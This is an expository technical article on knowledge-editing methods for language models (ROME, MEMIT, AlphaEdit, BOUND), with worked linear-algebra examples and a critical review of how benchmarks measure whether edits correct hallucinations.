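ROME changes a single matrix, the W₂ of one MLP block, written here as W. In the largest version of GPT-2, this matrix holds about 10 million of the 1.5 billion weights. It turns each input key k into a value Wk. To edit a fact, ROME needs the key that stands for the subject, a value that leads to the new answer, and a change to W that makes it map the key to the value.

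To compute **the key, k\***, the software runs the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and records the list of numbers entering W at the last token of the name. These numbers vary with the preceding words, so the software averages them over random openings (50 in the main text of the paper, 20 in its appendix). The relation "located in" does not affect k\* because it comes after the name.

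**The value, v\*.** The present value, Wk\*, leads the later layers to produce "Seattle". The software searches for a vector that leads them to produce "Paris" instead. It substitutes a trial vector z for the output of the MLP block, checks the prediction, and adjusts z by gradient descent for up to 20 steps to reduce

average of −log p("Paris" | opening + prompt) + penalty

The penalty grows as the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" move away from the original ones. It is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower while the location changes. No weights change during this search.

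The search accepts any vector that makes "Paris" probable, regardless of its other effects. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that editing tends to create shortcuts from a name to an answer rather than change what the model understands.

**The update.** Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys that W already handles, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit, meaning that it minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². A standard result about least squares then gives

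W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The new matrix Ŵ should still fit the old pairs as closely as possible, but it must satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. Minimizing an error under such a condition introduces one unknown vector, Λ:

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for K Kᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the update:

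Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value W now returns. The denominator is a single number. The product of the column Λ and the row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The true K is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text. Editing one fact in GPT-2 took about two seconds.

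The same equations show what happens to any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edit moves every value in the same direction, from the subject's old answer toward its new one, by a distance that depends on the overlap s. This overlap is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it, as measured through C.

### A two-dimensional example

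Real keys in GPT-2 have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the side effects. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The edited subject has the key k\* = (1, 0), and the editor wants the value v\* = (0, 1). Then

- Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / 1 = (−1, 1)
- Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0)
- Ŵ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k\* and keeps its value, (0, 1). But a third subject with the similar key (0.8, 0.6) now gets the value (0, 1.4) instead of (0.8, 0.6). Its key's overlap with k\* is 0.8, so its value moves 80% as far as the edited subject's, even though the edit was not meant to change it.

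In a language model, similar keys tend to belong to related subjects, so an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to another city is more likely to disturb answers about the Louvre than answers about a basketball player. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower itself have nearly the same key whatever the question, so the edit can also affect answers about its height.

The matrix C is meant to limit this damage. Suppose the Wikipedia sample contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each, and the similar key (0.8, 0.6) nine times. C then has the rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24), and the overlap of the similar key falls from 0.8 to 0.19. Its value becomes about (0.61, 0.79), much closer to the original. But the edit now changes the value of the key (0, 1), which it did not affect before, to (1.02, −0.02). The update protects common keys by allowing larger changes to rare ones. With thousands of dimensions,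 the damage can be spread across more directions, but a subject that rarely appears in the sample has little protection.

### ROME's first results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on two sets of facts. One was zsRE, an existing set of questions with correct answers. The other was a set they built themselves, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They used three main measures on CounterFact:

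- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one.
- Generalization applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt.
- Locality, which the paper calls specificity, is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true object remains more probable than the new one.

The neighbours are subjects with the same original answer as the edited subject. For the Eiffel Tower, they might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which are also in Paris. Meng and colleagues chose them because their keys are likely to be close to the edited subject's key. The zsRE test uses a random unrelated fact instead, and they found that this detects damage poorly. Every editor in their main zsRE comparison scored between 23% and 25% on the unrelated facts, close to the unedited model's 24%.

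Across 7,500 CounterFact edits made to GPT-2 one at a time, ROME had an efficacy of 100.0% and a generalization of 96.4%, while locality fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Ordinary finetuning of one layer reached the same efficacy but cut locality to 40.4%. Finetuning with a limit on how far each weight could move kept locality at 70.3%, but generalization was only 48.7%. Of the methods tested, only ROME did well on both generalization and locality.

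Text written by the edited models shows some problems that these percentages don't measure. After the edit that made Curie a medical researcher, GPT-2 wrote that he had collaborated with "the physician Joseph Lister" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The model applied the edit in new contexts, as generalization requires, but it also invented supporting details. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit a model will "guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence". The same could happen after an edit that inserts a true fact, so correcting one false answer may not stop the model from inventing details around it.

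Another edit changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. One continuation then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and it occurred despite the penalty meant to prevent it. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and models edited with limited finetuning. The ROME texts agreed with the inserted fact more often but were somewhat less fluent.

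ROME edits also work in only one direction. Editing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not update its answer about which landmark is in Seattle. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

### Many facts at once with MEMIT

A developer with a list of errors could apply ROME repeatedly, but each edit can disturb those before it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor notices the damage to the similar key and uses ROME again to restore its value. The second edit succeeds, but it moves the first subject from (0, 1) to (0.64, 0.36), most of the way back to its old value. Solving for both conditions together avoids this:

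| Matrix | Edited key (1, 0) | Similar key (0.8, 0.6) | Other key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| After one ROME edit | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) |
| After a second ROME edit to restore the similar key | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| Both conditions solved together | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.33, −0.33) |

The joint solution gets both chosen facts right. The cost falls on the other key, which nobody included in the calculation.

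Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to joint solutions for thousands of facts. MEMIT looks for the matrix that minimizes the squared error on the old pairs and the new pairs added together. If Δ is the change to the original matrix W₀, the least-squares condition becomes

Δ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = R K₁ᵀ

and therefore

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The symbols have these meanings:

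- K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, one per column.
- M₁ holds the values the editor wants for them.
- R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the gap between those values and the ones the matrix now returns.
- C₀ stands for the old keys. It is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys k, multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000.

A larger λ preserves old associations better but makes new ones harder to write. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME enforces the new value exactly, while MEMIT only approximates it. In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the edited subject only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The similar key would move half as far as under ROME, to (0.4, 1.0).

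MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J (layers 3 to 8), because earlier work had found that smaller changes to weights do less harm. For each fact, gradient descent finds a hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model produce the new object. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between that state and the current one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If each layer produces exactly its intended change, all six contribute equally. Changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so the software recomputes them after each step.

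When MEMIT edited 10,000 correct answers from the zsRE dataset into GPT-J, accuracy on the edited questions rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and on rewordings of them from 25.8% to 89.7%. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. These results were a large advance in 2022, when other editors had handled at most a few dozen facts.

On 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT's efficacy was 98.9% in GPT-J and 97.2% in GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights. Locality fell by about ten points in both models, far more than after a single ROME edit. Meng and colleagues also applied ROME to the same 10,000 facts one after another in GPT-J. It worked well for the first ten edits but had begun to fail by the 32nd. By the end, efficacy, generalization and locality were all about 50%, which is chance level for choosing between the old and new objects. Some kinds of fact, such as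 the sport an athlete plays, were hard for every method to edit.

### Protecting other facts with AlphaEdit

The 10,000 MEMIT edits were made in a single batch, but developers discover errors over time and would have to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J one by one. Locality declined steadily, as it had with ROME, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME did.

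AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) restricts the directions in which an edit may change the matrix. ROME and MEMIT also have explicit means of preserving old facts, through C and C₀, although Suresh and Hariharan (2026) write in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that they have none. MEMIT balances damage to old facts against success on the new ones, while AlphaEdit is designed to prevent any damage to a chosen sample of old facts.

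The sample consists of keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia fact triples. Among the thousands of directions in which a key can point, these keys use some heavily and others hardly at all. AlphaEdit finds the nearly unused directions from the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ and builds a projection matrix P, which removes from any vector the part that lies in the used directions. For a sampled key k₀, Pk₀ is then zero. If the software adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ,

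(W + ΔP) k₀ = Wk₀ + ΔPk₀ = Wk₀

and the value of k₀ does not change, however large the edit is. Within this restriction, AlphaEdit fits the new facts, keeps the update small, and avoids disturbing the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ. The solution closely resembles MEMIT's:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ P (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here Δ already includes the projection, and I is the identity matrix, which comes from the requirement to keep the update small.

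The last row of the two-dimensional table shows the idea without that requirement. With (0.8, 0.6) as the only protected key, the unused direction is (0.6, −0.8). An edit along this direction can change the output for (1, 0) as desired without affecting the output for the protected key. If the sample also contained (0, 1), the two protected keys would span the plane, P would be zero, and no edit would be possible. AlphaEdit works in a language model because the model's keys have enough dimensions to leave some almost unused.

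Almost is an important qualification. In real models hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues set a threshold and treated every direction below it as empty. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys, and a neighbouring subject outside the sample has no guarantee at all. The original CounterFact results show the effect of this:

| Method and model | Number of edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality before → after |
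|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | One at a time | 100.0% | 96.4% | 78.1% → 75.4% |
| ROME, GPT-J | One at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 83.0% → 78.9% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 83.5% → 50.2% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 83.5% → 73.7% |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX | 10,000 together | 97.2% | 82.2% | 81.6% → 70.8% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3 (8 billion weights) | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 89.5% → 51.6% |
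| AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 (8 billion weights) | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 89.5% → 67.9% |

On LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta, AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT on every measure. But locality fell by more than 21 points, despite a proof that the edits leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof applies to the keys in the sample, while the locality test uses the subjects that edits are most likely to harm.

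MEMIT's poor result on LLaMA-3 seems to come largely from making the edits in sequence. In *CoME*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) used it to edit 10,000 CounterFact facts at once in the same model and measured an efficacy of 94.9%. Their method also tries to remove the old answer while writing the new one, in case the two compete. Adding it to MEMIT helped only slightly in that test, raising efficacy to 95.7% while locality fell from 59.6% to 59.0%.

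Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit experiments with the original code. For LLaMA-3, they measured 99.3% efficacy, 93.4% generalization and 69.0% locality, close to the published values. They could not reproduce the consistency score, which compares the edited model's text with reference texts. The AlphaEdit paper reports 32.4 for LLaMA-3, but they obtained 3.4.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to about 3,000, the largest number tested in the original study, and deteriorated after about 5,000. The two-dimensional example suggests why, since each new fact uses some of the limited room that the protected keys leave free. The benefits also varied across newer models. In a LLaMA model with 1 billion weights, efficacy reached only 91.7% and locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this variation to differences in design, because the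 editing code relies on assumptions about how a model's layers are arranged and how names are split into tokens.

### What the editor must already know

Every method here starts with an edit request that someone has to write. The gradient descent that finds v\* uses the new object as its target, so the editor must know which subject the model gets wrong and what the right answer is. To correct a made-up expansion of "PGGB", for example, the editor must first notice that it is false and find the real one.

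The equations contain no test of whether the new object is true, so a mistaken correction would work as well as a sound one. Editing methods score highly on CounterFact because they can write falsehoods into a model, and Meng and colleagues warn in both papers that an attacker could use the methods to insert false information. If a developer edited a model to match the SimpleQA reference answers, the wrong ones could put new errors into its weights.

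A benchmark supplies a list of errors with their corrections. GPT-5 gave about 1,900 wrong answers in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues. MEMIT has handled that many edits in smaller models, and OpenAI, which has the weights, could in principle try it on GPT-5. The score on those questions would probably rise. But users ask about many subjects that are not on any list, and the edits would not help the model answer those questions correctly or decline to answer.

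For some questions, someone editing the weights has no correction to insert. A model that invents a stranger's birthday should abstain instead, and the editor may not know the date either. The editor could try to write "unknown" as the new object, but would still have to name each stranger in advance.

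## Testing whether an edit corrected the hallucination

ROME's efficacy of 100% on CounterFact means that every edit made the new object more probable than the old one. It doesn't mean that the model was wrong before the edit, or that it now answers the question correctly. Researchers have since built harder tests, and the success rate falls as the tests get closer to ordinary use. Most of this work uses open models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

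### Was the answer wrong before the edit?

An edit can correct a hallucination only if the model was wrong before the edit, but older test sets do not ensure that it was. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B on three of these sets before editing it. Its accuracy was already 37.5% on zsRE, 47.4% on a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61.4% on a set of biographies.

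Weak methods can look effective when the model already answers many of the questions correctly before editing. On the biographies, one form of finetuning raised accuracy from 61.3% to 66.7%. That gain equals only 14% of the questions the model had originally gotten wrong, far below the two-thirds success rate that the final accuracy alone would suggest. CounterFact avoids this problem by inserting false objects, but it therefore doesn't test whether a method can correct errors.

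HalluEditBench, the test set that Huang and colleagues built, contains only questions that a model had answered wrongly. They collected 143,557 fact triples from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped those that would produce a question with several right answers, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada. They turned the rest into questions and asked them of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. Each model gave between 12,600 and 14,400 answers that disagreed with Wikidata, and the test set uses about 2,000 of these per model.

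Some of these verified errors count as hallucinations under only some definitions. In the paper's example, a model names Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, although Jakub Pachocki had replaced him. Bang and colleagues would call this a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination, because the answer agrees with older training data. Before any edit, the models could also answer some of the questions correctly in another format, such as multiple choice.

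HalluEditBench has five measures:

- Efficacy is accuracy on the question that exposed the error, so it starts at 0%.
- Generalization is accuracy on a rewording, on two yes-or-no questions, on a multiple-choice version and on a reversed question that asks for the subject.
- Portability is accuracy on questions that use the new fact as one step in a chain.
- Locality is the share of answers that stay the same on questions about another attribute of the same subject, such as who is the chief executive of OpenAI.
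- Robustness is the share of cases in which the model stands by the new answer when a user disputes it, over up to ten turns.

The two methods with the highest efficacy do not change the model's weights. In-context editing puts the correct fact in the prompt. GRACE stores each correction in a separate list, and when a later question resembles a stored one, it inserts a stored vector into the model's computation. LoRA (finetuning through small added matrices), ROME, MEMIT and two forms of single-layer finetuning followed, in roughly descending order. One of the single-layer methods, FT-M, had scored almost 100% on all three older sets but corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral.

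Methods with high efficacy often did not score well on the other measures. Models edited with GRACE did worse than the unedited models on every type of generalization question. In-context editing was the only method that clearly improved generalization, but models often abandoned its corrections when a user objected. ROME and MEMIT edits in Llama3-8B and Mistral hardly weakened over ten objections. This persistence is useful only if the edit was right, because a harmful wrong edit would persist too.

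In-context editing also has limited practical value for repairing a model, even when it succeeds. The correct sentence has to be in the prompt every time, so the software needs a retrieval system to find it. Whenever retrieval fails, the model still gives its own wrong answer.

### Does the edit survive free generation?

Even when a model's errors have been verified, the test result depends on how the evaluator obtains the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the QAEdit dataset from 19,249 questions in three question-answering tests, including all of SimpleQA. They used only the questions each model had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. They edited one fact at a time, starting from the original model each time, and then let the edited model answer freely.

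Six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors in Llama-2-7b-chat. Average success on QAEdit is about 96% under the protocol usual in editing research. ROME's success rate on this model fell from 95.5% to 58.5%. Results varied widely between methods, with FT-M correcting 61.1% of the errors and GRACE only 1.2%.

Harder questions explain little of this difference. When Yang and colleagues applied the new protocol to the older sets, average success across three models fell from about 96% to 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

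One difference between the protocols is whether they use teacher forcing. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and each name is one token. Under teacher forcing, the software checks the model's prediction for the first token, then feeds the model "Horacio" whatever it predicted. A model that would have started with "Walter" can still predict "Coppola" after "Horacio" and get half the marks. In normal use, nobody supplies the correct first name, so the model continues from its own mistake.

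The gap between a model's score under teacher forcing and how often it generates the whole answer correctly grows with the length of the answer. If a model predicts each token correctly 90% of the time, given the right tokens before it, its average score under teacher forcing is 90%. But it produces a complete four-token answer correctly only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

The usual protocol also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides faults that appear after that point. In one case the right answer was "April 1st", and an edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In another, the model gave the right name, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and then kept repeating it.

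Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions to measure the effect of each difference. Each row in the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in a second memory and uses a router to choose between the two memories.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
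| Add an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Replace token matching with a language model judge | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME's largest loss, almost 23 points, comes from letting the model decide when to stop, although Yang and colleagues emphasize teacher forcing. The order in which the changes are made affects how large each effect appears. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points, and letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by nearly 48.

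It is debatable whether running on past the answer counts as a failed edit. A user who reads "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times still gets the right name, and software could trim the repetition. "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" is different because the extra words add a false claim. Models trained only to continue text may also run on without any editing, and the experiment doesn't separate this from damage done by the edit. The 55.6% for ROME is therefore a fair estimate of how often the whole reply is acceptable, but it probably understates how often the edit supplied the right fact.

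The table also shows why GRACE can lead on HalluEditBench and almost completely fail on QAEdit. HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the same question that exposed the error, which GRACE can match to its stored entry. QAEdit puts "Please answer the question" in front of the question, and this instruction alone reduced GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text after a right answer. That fits WISE but not GRACE, which gave almost no right answers once the instruction was added.

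ROME is less sensitive to wording, but it still corrects fewer errors when the question is paraphrased. Under free generation, it corrected 58.5% of the errors in Llama-2-7b-chat on the original question and 41.1% on a paraphrase. In Llama-3-8b, the figures were 69.1% and 57.0%.

The two benchmarks also seem to give conflicting results on side effects. In QAEdit, a single ROME edit left at least 92% of the answers to unrelated questions unchanged. In HalluEditBench, ROME's locality was below 40% on Llama3-8B and Mistral. The difference is probably due to the choice of questions. After an edit about Grete Stern, a QAEdit question might be when a clock tower in London was built, whereas a HalluEditBench question would concern something else about Stern, for which ROME's key is nearly the same. HalluEditBench also counts every changed answer as damage, even if the new answer is better.

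Some of the reference answers are doubtful too. One edit counts as successful if the model learns to answer that Mary Kom was the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. That answer is false, because women had been nominated decades before Kom joined in 2016.

### Does the model learn the meaning of the new fact?

A model could pass these tests by linking a name to an answer and ignoring the words between them. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, by Liu and colleagues, tests this with negation. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when "is" becomes "is not".

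Liu and colleagues edited 2,000 facts, in batches of 100, with each of nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They counted how often the model produced exactly the new answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method and dataset | Plain prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, a version of CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| AlphaEdit, a version of CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
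| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| AlphaEdit, Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

In the first four rows, the model gave the new answer after most edits, even when the prompt had ruled it out. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four of their datasets, but the last two rows contradict this, because adding "not" removed the new answer in most cases on Wiki-Counterfact. They also write that negation errors are usually more frequent on this dataset, although their tables show the lowest rates there.

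The second measure, the usual efficacy, checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. MEMIT scored 94.6% on plain prompts from Wiki-Counterfact and 80.3% on negated ones, yet a user would see the new answer after 6% of the negated prompts. This is possible because a third continuation can be more probable than either answer. It is unclear why Wiki-Counterfact differs so much. Long answers may contribute, because an exact match requires every token to be right.

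The larger gap is that Liu and colleagues do not report how the unedited model completes the negated prompts. If it often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it already handled negation badly, and the edit only replaced one answer with another. If it rarely does, the edit created a new fault. Without this baseline, the 69.4% does not show how much of the problem comes from editing.

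They also reversed the experiment by inserting the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English. On a version of CounterFact with edits negated in this way, the MEMIT-edited model completed 81.5% of the plain prompts with the answer that the edit denied. This is unsurprising because the edit acts at the last token of the name, before the model has processed "is" or "is not".

This result matters for hallucinations because someone editing a model often knows that an answer is false but doesn't know the right one. Trying to insert "PGGB does not stand for Perfect Guard Group Buy" would probably make the model more likely to give that false expansion.

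In a second test, Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. After AlphaEdit had changed Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of the prompts from a version of CounterFact but judged only 76.5% of the corresponding statements true. When MEMIT edited the same model, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit, they were 86.0% and 31.2%.

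These scores are somewhat low because they exclude statements that the model accepted as true both before and after the edit, but include those it accepted only before it. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 100 statements before the edit, and afterwards accepts 15 of those 20 and 50 of the other 80. The reported accuracy would be 50 out of 85, or 59%, although the edited model accepts 65 of the 100 statements.

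Elhelo and colleagues found similar gaps between formats in unedited models, so part of the gap after editing may be normal. The tests still show that an edit can change one completion without changing everything the model produces about the fact, but they don't establish that all edits are meaningless shortcuts.

### Do the consequences follow?

Correcting one fact should also change a model's answers to related questions. If its answer for OpenAI's chief scientist is corrected from Sutskever to Pachocki, its answer for the chief scientist's country of birth should change from Russia to Poland. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RippleEdits, a test set for these effects, and *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested them with questions that require combining several facts. Both found that editing methods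 often fail to update the related answers.

HalluEditBench extends the chains to six steps. An example in the instructions for writing the questions goes from the founder of Amazon to his spouse, her university, and the university's city, state and country. In-context editing slightly improved accuracy on these longer questions. Most of the other methods left the models less accurate than before.

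The unedited models answered some of the longer questions correctly even though they had failed every question about the first step. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the final answers. The models may also have been right by coincidence. A model that names the wrong founder of Amazon can still reach "United States" after six steps, because the same steps lead there from many American founders. So a right answer to a long question is weak evidence that the model used the new fact.

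A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. To answer the question about the chief scientist's birthplace, the model needs Pachocki's birthplace, which the edit didn't supply. Huang and colleagues describe no check that the models could answer the later steps before the edit. If a model gets each later step right 70% of the time, independently, even a perfect edit gives a complete chain only 70% of the time for two steps and 17% for six (0.7⁵).

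Mistakes in the reference answers also accumulate. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and Huang and colleagues then inspected them. But the example they gave GPT-4o names MacKenzie Scott as the spouse of Amazon's founder, although the couple divorced in 2019.

Better test sets could reduce these practical difficulties. Hase and colleagues raise a more basic one in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024). They treat editing as a form of belief revision, the problem of how someone who accepts a new statement should change their other beliefs. Philosophers have worked on this for decades without agreeing on a solution, so an evaluator has no standard list of the consequences of an edit to test.

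The difficulty is clearest for edits that insert a false statement. Suppose an edit makes a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. The model could infer that builders moved the tower, that architects designed it for Paris, or that Paris has a copy. Whether Seattle ever had a Space Needle depends on which explanation is right. The edit doesn't specify one, and because the statement is false, nobody can look up the answer.

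When an edit makes a true correction, facts about the world determine more of what else should change, but many of these consequences are only probable. Suppose an edit corrects a scientist's birthplace from Russia to Poland. If 95% of people born in Poland grew up speaking Polish, and the model has no other information about her, it should now assign a probability of about 95% to Polish being her first language. If the model also has information that her parents were Russian diplomats, the probability should be much lower. A test that accepts only "Polish" would penalize a model for taking her parents' background into account.

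Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset from Wikidata in which an ideal reasoner calculates exactly how every probability should change after an edit. Outside that dataset, an evaluator would have to supply the frequencies and background beliefs, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

### Does the model survive many edits?

A developer who corrects errors as users report them will edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another, then testing all of them with free generation. ROME and MEMIT had each corrected more than half of the errors when each edit was made alone, but after the 1,000 edits with either method, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the questions correctly.

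Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the methods other than FT-M, but their table gives about 3%. The higher figure matches the average with FT-M included. After editing with FT-M, Llama-2-7b-chat still answered 53.1% of the edited questions correctly and Llama-3-8b answered 22.9%, but they preserved only 7.2% and 0.4% of their answers to unrelated questions.

GRACE had the opposite result. It preserved every unrelated answer but gave the corrected answer to only about 2% of the edited questions. A method that rarely changes anything can easily achieve perfect locality, so locality means little unless efficacy is measured too.

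The damage begins long before 1,000 edits. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 corrections to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20. The success rate for the first batch started high but fell sharply as they added the others. The later batches also had lower success rates from the start, so the altered model had become harder to edit.

MEMIT worked better with larger batches, and best when it made all 1,000 edits together. But accuracy on the questions stayed below 30% for every combination of method and batch size. MEMIT's much higher efficacy after 10,000 edits in GPT-J was measured with an easier test, which compares two probabilities.

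The negation experiments tested AlphaEdit, which QAEdit did not include. After 2,000 edits made in batches, AlphaEdit still produced the new answer to plain prompts in 95.6% of cases in the experiments' version of CounterFact and 65.4% in Wiki-Counterfact, so a method can still work after that many edits. These prompts had the same form as the edits and no added instruction, which made the test easier than QAEdit.

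The same experiments suggest that most of AlphaEdit's lead in efficacy comes from protecting earlier edits rather than from its projection matrix. In the original AlphaEdit paper, MEMIT reached only 65.7% efficacy on Llama-3 after 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues modified the older methods to protect the facts from earlier batches, as AlphaEdit does. With this change, MEMIT gave the new answer in 98.2% of cases, slightly more often than AlphaEdit, even though the measure was stricter than in the original paper. The projection may still protect unrelated facts better, but Liu and colleagues did not measure locality.

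### Changing a tendency: invented software packages

The tests so far check whether an edit corrected a particular fact. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce a whole class of errors. Programmers often ask models which Python packages to use, and some of the recommended packages don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious software under one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it.

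ROME needs a subject and a new object, which a request such as "recommend packages for working with weather data" does not supply. Liu and colleagues propose a method, BOUND, that starts from examples of real and invented packages that the model has recommended. They asked three models each question five times and kept the questions for which more than half of the answers contained an invented package. They counted a package as real if it was in the Python Package Index and had a release before the model's training data ended.

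For each edit, BOUND uses 50 of these questions. It first estimates which weight matrices most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones, and selects five. It then adds small trainable LoRA matrices beside them and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training reduces the sum

loss = L(real) + 0.15 × L(invented) + 0.03 × L(change)

L(real) is the average negative log probability of the tokens in a list of real packages that the model had recommended. L(invented) is the average −log(1 − p) over invented names, where p is the model's length-adjusted probability for the name. This term falls as the invented name becomes less likely, from about 0.69 when p is 50% to 0.01 when p is 1%. L(change) measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones on the same question and on prompts about real packages.

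Averaged over DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, the share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 44.6% to 9.0% on the questions used for editing. More importantly, it fell from 44.2% to 15.3% on hundreds of questions not used for editing. No method discussed above achieved a comparable reduction in errors that nobody had listed in advance.

The same study shows why the share of invented names is not enough to judge an edit. In these figures for Llama-3.1 on unused questions, an answer counts as "containing a real package" if it has at least one:

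| Method | Answers containing an invented package | Invented share of all packages | Answers containing a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.7% | 43.0% | 81.8% |
| BOUND | 40.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT | 73.9% | 38.7% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 15.9% | 43.3% | 1.5% |

ROME has the best result in the first column, but it almost stopped the model from recommending real packages, and the names the model still recommended were as unreliable as before. ROME was poorly suited to this task, so its result doesn't show that BOUND would be better at correcting single facts.

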